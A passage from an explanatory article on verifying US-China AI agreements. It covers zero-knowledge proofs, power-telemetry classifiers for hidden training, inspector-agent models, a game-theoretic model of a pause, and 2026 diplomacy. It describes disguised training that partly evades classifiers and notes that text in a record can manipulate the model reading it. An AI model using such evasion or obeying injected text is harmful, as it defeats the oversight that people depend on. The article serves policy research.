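Zero-knowledge proofs, which could also be used to verify warheads, would make the sealed room unnecessary, because no foreign computer would have to handle the host's data. Their drawback is the computation they require. Cankaya bases his estimate of it on zkLLM, a system for proving that a language model's computation was done correctly. Proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip.

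Three thousand such proofs would keep 28 chips busy for a day, a trivial share of a fleet of 200,000. If the computation needed per proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as the zkLLM results suggest, a model 100 times larger would need about 280 chips, still less than 0.2 per cent of the fleet. Random sampling makes this feasible, because proving all 17 billion requests would take far too much computation.

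The estimate for larger models is an extrapolation. Proofs also use whole-number arithmetic and don't reproduce the chips' rounding, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the recorded one. Accepting such differences would allow some of the leeway that exact recomputation removes. Cankaya therefore keeps proofs as a second option in case they improve.

### Telling training from inference

Recomputation confirms that the host declared its work truthfully. Several researchers train classifiers on physical signs of what a chip is doing to detect undeclared work, so this part of the monitor relies on machine learning.

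Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of NVIDIA chip during 1,404 runs. A random forest learned to distinguish training from everything else. It classified 98.2 per cent of the runs correctly, caught 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. On the workloads that were hardest to classify, including training that they had disguised as something else, accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent.

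A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another. Classifiers trained on chips for home computers were often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-centre chips, much as the Nevada formula failed in Kazakhstan. The study did not test Chinese chips.

A host could fake readings from its own chips unless the chips had protections that don't yet exist. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and measuring the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models absent from its training data.

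The researchers also recorded four kinds of disguised training, each of which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the fourth disguise raised that figure to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers wrote the rule after they had seen the disguise, and a state that wanted to cheat would try to invent a new one.

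The probe also measured one chip at a time. A site's main power meter would record everything at once, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats its reading as the sum of one large training run and many smaller jobs. A classifier would have to distinguish the large run from the smaller jobs.

### A million workloads a day

Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would wrongly flag 30,600 of every million harmless ones. If 100 hidden training jobs ran among a million harmless workloads, it would catch about 99, and only 0.3 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. To confirm a rate that low, testers would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, and the study had 537.

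Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator could accept more false alarms in order to catch every training run, but this would suit a domestic regulator better than a rival state. The monitor could instead require several alarms in a row, because a large training run lasts for weeks. If the classifier's errors were independent, about 29 in a million harmless workloads would trigger three alarms in a row. But a scientific program that looks like training will probably look like training every time, so this rule would mostly remove random errors and leave the systematic ones.

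The classifier would be more useful for choosing which records to recompute. Suppose the inspecting state spends half of its 3,000 checks on flagged work and the other half at random. Even if the host could fool the classifier completely, the 1,500 random checks would have a 78 per cent chance of finding forbidden work that made up 0.1 per cent of the records. A false alarm would lead to a recomputation inside the sealed room, and the inspecting state would never need to learn of it.

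For some sites, states could avoid classification. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would be fast enough to send answers to customers' questions, but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors could check the limit by examining the wiring and network equipment.

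### Models that judge how people use AI

A computer can check whether a model is on the approved list by comparing hashes, but deciding whether an answer helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. There are far too many answers for people to read, even if the host let them. Cankaya proposes "inspector agents", language models that would read the sampled records inside the sealed room and return a verdict.

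Parts of this already exist. Anthropic's Clio summarises how customers use the company's models without showing staff the conversations, and Anthropic keeps it separate from automatic enforcement. In Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can leak.

None of these has a measured error rate for work like a treaty inspector's. If an inspector agent read 3,000 harmless records daily and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would raise 30 false alarms a day, or about 11,000 a year. To clear itself, the host might have to disclose what its customers had asked. Text in a record can also manipulate the model that reads it, a risk that doesn't arise with seismic recordings.

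The states would also have to decide whose model judges the records. If each of the three clusters used its own model, and each model erred independently on 1 per cent of records, the clusters would disagree on about 90 of each day's 3,000 records, and the sealed room is supposed to release nothing until they agree. If all the clusters used the same model, whoever trained it could plant a flaw that no efficient test would detect, as they could in a warhead monitor.

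The difference between calculation and judgement runs through the whole design:

| Question | Method | Does a trained model judge? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work produce this output? | Recomputation | No | Exact matches for inference on NVIDIA chips |
| Is the AI model on the approved list? | Comparing hashes | No | A routine technique |
| Is a chip training a model? | Classifier using power or chip readings | Yes | 97 to 98 per cent accuracy, lower for some disguised work |
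| Did someone use the model for a banned purpose? | Language model reading a sample | Yes | No error rate for treaty work |

Rules that need only the first two rows would be much easier to verify, because two rivals who distrust each other's opinions can both repeat a calculation. A ban on certain uses would depend most on a model's judgement. A cap on training falls in between, because recomputation can check declared runs, but finding undeclared ones also requires classifiers or physical limits.

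### Checks on AI research

Some agreements might also try to slow AI research, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. A fixed cap on training therefore becomes less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart count these improvements among the main difficulties of verification.

Data-centre monitors can do little about research into better machine-learning methods. An experiment may need far fewer chips than a large training run, and its result can be a single number, such as how much a new method improved a test score. Even a strict limit on outgoing data would let that number through.

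Besides using whistleblower programmes and interviews, states could monitor where AI researchers work, so that they would notice if a group of experts quietly left their jobs. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such monitoring. Harack and colleagues think that checks on personnel are quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

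The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know of it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A secret project of 500 people would then have a 99 per cent chance of at least one report within the year, and a research group of 50 would have a 39 per cent chance. The figure for the small group is probably too high, because its leaders can choose people they trust, and colleagues who know each other well are less likely to act independently.

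## Whether rivals would strike a bargain over AI monitoring

Washington and Beijing would have to want an agreement before anyone could install the devices designed to monitor data centres, even if engineers had finished all of them. People who work on AI verification disagree about how much improving the monitors would help persuade the two governments.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, is the most optimistic about a bargain. It argues that rivals could not agree on nuclear limits until they had the technology to check each other's promises, and that AI now needs similar technology. History only partly supports this. Better satellites probably helped the superpowers limit missiles in 1972. But the center also says the superpowers needed to verify the number of warheads, and New START inspectors counted warheads by eye.

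*AI needs trust*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims more modestly that AI arms control will fail if states can't check each other's commitments. That leaves open whether it would succeed if they could. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blog post by David (in Somerville) (2026), gives a more concrete reason for optimism. If states agreed to pause AI training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With working monitors, the data centres could reopen for permitted work, so each side would give up much less by signing.

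### Which treaties got strict checks

Wan and colleagues at Uppsala University asked whether states build stricter verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each had a weight of 2. Whether inspections are automatic or can be delayed or refused by a state, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover, each had a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national technical means had lower weights.

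| Agreement | Score | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspect each other |
| New START | 56.84 | The United States and Russia inspect each other |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspect each other |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 | The IAEA inspects Iran |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | Members fly observation planes over each other |
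| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | No standing inspectorate |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Members may visit each other's stations |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Members mostly watch from outside |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions. Biological weapons are extremely dangerous, yet the treaty covering them scores about half as much as Open Skies. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry mattered more than danger. The superpowers had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them.

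The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, because it ranks fourth although only Iran had to accept its inspections. The index also came out of a two-day workshop, and its weights are a matter of judgement. A more serious problem is that the index covers only agreements that states reached. The United States and the Soviet Union were about as symmetrical in 1963, when they failed to agree on a complete test ban, as in 1987, when they signed the INF Treaty. Symmetry may help explain how strict a treaty is without explaining whether rivals sign one.

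For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events. They think deep access to AI systems or training data would be much harder to introduce and justify.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley examines an agreement of roughly this kind. Neither the United States nor China could carry out a training run above an agreed amount of computation without declaring it in advance and letting the other side monitor it. Each would pass laws requiring AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and request managed access if something looked wrong.

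The agreement would give warning without limiting how capable AI could become, so both countries could keep developing it. Daley thinks they might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A government that expected a lead to become permanent would have little reason to announce its progress. Daley assumes that both sides have something to gain but does not try to show it.

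Even then, better monitoring could set off the loop Daley fears, in which the host's fear of spying and domestic opponents' demands for more access reinforce each other. A rival with a good model might infer from the records of declared runs how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips.

Daley takes the domestic part of this argument from Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, who found that the ability to monitor never settled by itself what counted as adequate monitoring. Muffled nuclear explosions were possible, but opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made them look easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult they were. For AI, opponents could ask how small an undeclared run the monitor would catch, or how it would add up a run split among several companies. Some of these questions will reveal real defects,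 but Daley warns that others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

The 150-kiloton test limit supports only part of this. Doubts about verification helped delay its ratification even though the Soviet Union was largely complying. But better measurements eased those doubts.

One of the two ways Daley suggests to slow the loop down is "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from everything else the monitor could learn and letting the host check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six small tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown filterability would work against a hostile state. Much of the leakage would also come from combining treaty data with satellite images, hiring records and other material that no treaty controls.

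His other suggestion is that a panel both sides trust should test possible ways to cheat, under conditions agreed in advance, and publish its conclusions but not the methods. A senator who objected to a treaty because of some new trick would then have to explain why the panel's tests were wrong. Such a panel would be hard to find, since in 1959 every scientist in Geneva ended up with a position that matched his nationality.

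Daley also insists that monitors detect violations quickly. If a monitor finds a forbidden training run only after developers have trained and copied the model, the rival gets no warning, so the checks would have to operate during training.

### How long a pause could last

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time a government would have to respond to cheating. Gan models a stricter agreement, a pause in developing more capable AI, between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop capability research but continue safety research.

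Before the pause, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have fewer and fewer ideas left to borrow. Gan uses this catch-up time as the response window, the time the leader has to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

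The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, even if nobody has cheated yet. Gan assumes that each country's computing capacity doubles every six months and its capacity for research doubles every year. A secret programme that begins later has more chips to work with, so it catches up in 8.6 months if it starts one year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it starts after two.

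The model then asks whether cheating pays. Each country's outcome has a value:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly and escapes detection in time
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances.

If the monitoring would report a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is

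1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>

A cheater who is caught in time ends up in the race, so a country will comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) + 3.2 × e<sup>−*mw*</sup>

which works out as *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and no country will pay more than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if

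*w* ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

In the main example, the window falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
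| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing capacity | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

In Gan's model, shared safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8 of the assumed 36-month pause. The model doesn't apply after that, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

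In the main example, the monitor has to catch a secret programme within 12 months only 32 per cent of the time at the start of the pause. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, although 68 per cent of attempts would succeed. The most monitoring that the two countries would pay for catches just under half. Under Gan's formula for a stricter standard, holding a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that want "sufficient confidence" would probably not sign an agreement with a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating.

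The model also leaves out the two problems that matter most for a machine-learning monitor. One is false findings. If these gave two honest countries a 10 per cent chance of falling back into the race, the value of pausing would fall from 2.5 to 2.35, the shortest workable window would rise to about 9.8 months, and the agreement would hold only until about month 8.

The model also includes only the financial cost of monitoring, although Coe and Vaynman argue that exposed secrets are the usual obstacle to such deals. If a better machine-learning monitor halved that cost but revealed secrets that each government valued at the amount it saved, the agreement would still end at month 18.9. Daley essentially argues that AI could produce this result or a worse one.

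The dates also depend on other assumptions. Gan chose the four values without evidence. The model counts a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it during the pause, even though, in the same calculations, a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced AI first. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those of the scenario behind the model, in which racing at full speed leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter its rival. Even when all the conditions hold, both countries may still race if each expects the other to.

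The exact months are therefore not forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it holds in every variant where the window starts above zero. The window shrinks because chips keep arriving, so an agreement that also limited new data centres would presumably slow the shrinking.

Gan's results also complicate the Uppsala finding. Rivals with equal abilities may be better placed to demand strict inspections from each other, but they would also need more monitoring because they have less time to respond when one of them cheats. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

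### Work that can start before a deal

Panda and McKeon think researchers should prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely. They also want the AI field to bring in technical advisers, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. The two communities have begun to meet. A Federation of American Scientists report (FAS 2026) describes an event where specialists discussed which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI. Panda wrote one of the background papers.

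Panda and McKeon consider verification one of the few areas where comparing AI with nuclear weapons is still useful. They are otherwise wary of the comparison, and Panda has co-written an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on its problems. Both worry that good technical work may never lead to a diplomatic agreement or a lasting institution.

Daley similarly argues that nuclear arms control offers lessons about access, leaks and tolerable uncertainty, but that it depended partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and that each could destroy the other. A race for AI might end with one country permanently ahead, which would give the leader much less reason to hold back.

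Early technical work has a mixed record. An international Group of Scientific Experts began work in the 1970s, long before governments were ready to sign a nuclear test-ban treaty, and spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the test-ban monitoring network. The Geneva experts of 1958 took only weeks, and data from the next American tests contradicted their estimates. Early work probably helps most when there is time to test the methods together before negotiating over the results.

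AI developers are unlikely to have two decades, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what each monitor detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Harack and colleagues argue that investing in verification now can widen political choices later.

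Koopmanschap and Barten note that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Their survey of verification methods also does not cover how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Daley's scheme depends heavily on such checks, because national laws would produce the records. A government could enforce the law strictly against its companies and quietly exempt its own military projects.

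### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their teams had prepared for the agreement during trade talks the weekend before, where they also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

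*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Each side wants to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions verification in the quoted passage. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers, while the Chinese government and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "AI". This doesn't matter in practice for a dialogue, but a treaty would need an exact shared definition of what it covered. Panda and McKeon call definitions "really annoying (and critical)".

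The channel has a similar gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments have not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, one government could use the channel to ask the other privately about an alarm before accusing it in public, as Washington and Moscow did through their Standing Consultative Commission. For that, the channel would need rules on deadlines and evidence.

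American officials have also set limits on where the talks can lead. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Kratsios would probably object to a jointly run technical body like the one Daley describes. An arrangement in which each government inspects the other and draws its own conclusions, as under New START, might be easier for Washington to defend at home.

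Chinese officials have sounded more welcoming, though no more specific. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to work together to prevent misuse of the technology, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson repeated a few days later that China was willing to keep talking. That willingness may not extend to inspections. In the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, China wanted to require a two-thirds vote before inspectors could visit a suspected test site.

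Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that commitment appeared in no written statement after the talks. It would also be very hard to verify, since an inspector who examined a weapon could not tell whether a person would make the decision in a war.

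Scholars have gone further than their governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, including the Chinese international relations scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. The paper explores how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. It discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust.

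Shih and colleagues do not propose a treaty. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities and industry. The paper shows that some Chinese scholars are willing to work openly on verification with Western colleagues. It does not commit the Chinese government, which has not yet said publicly what monitoring it would accept in its data centres.
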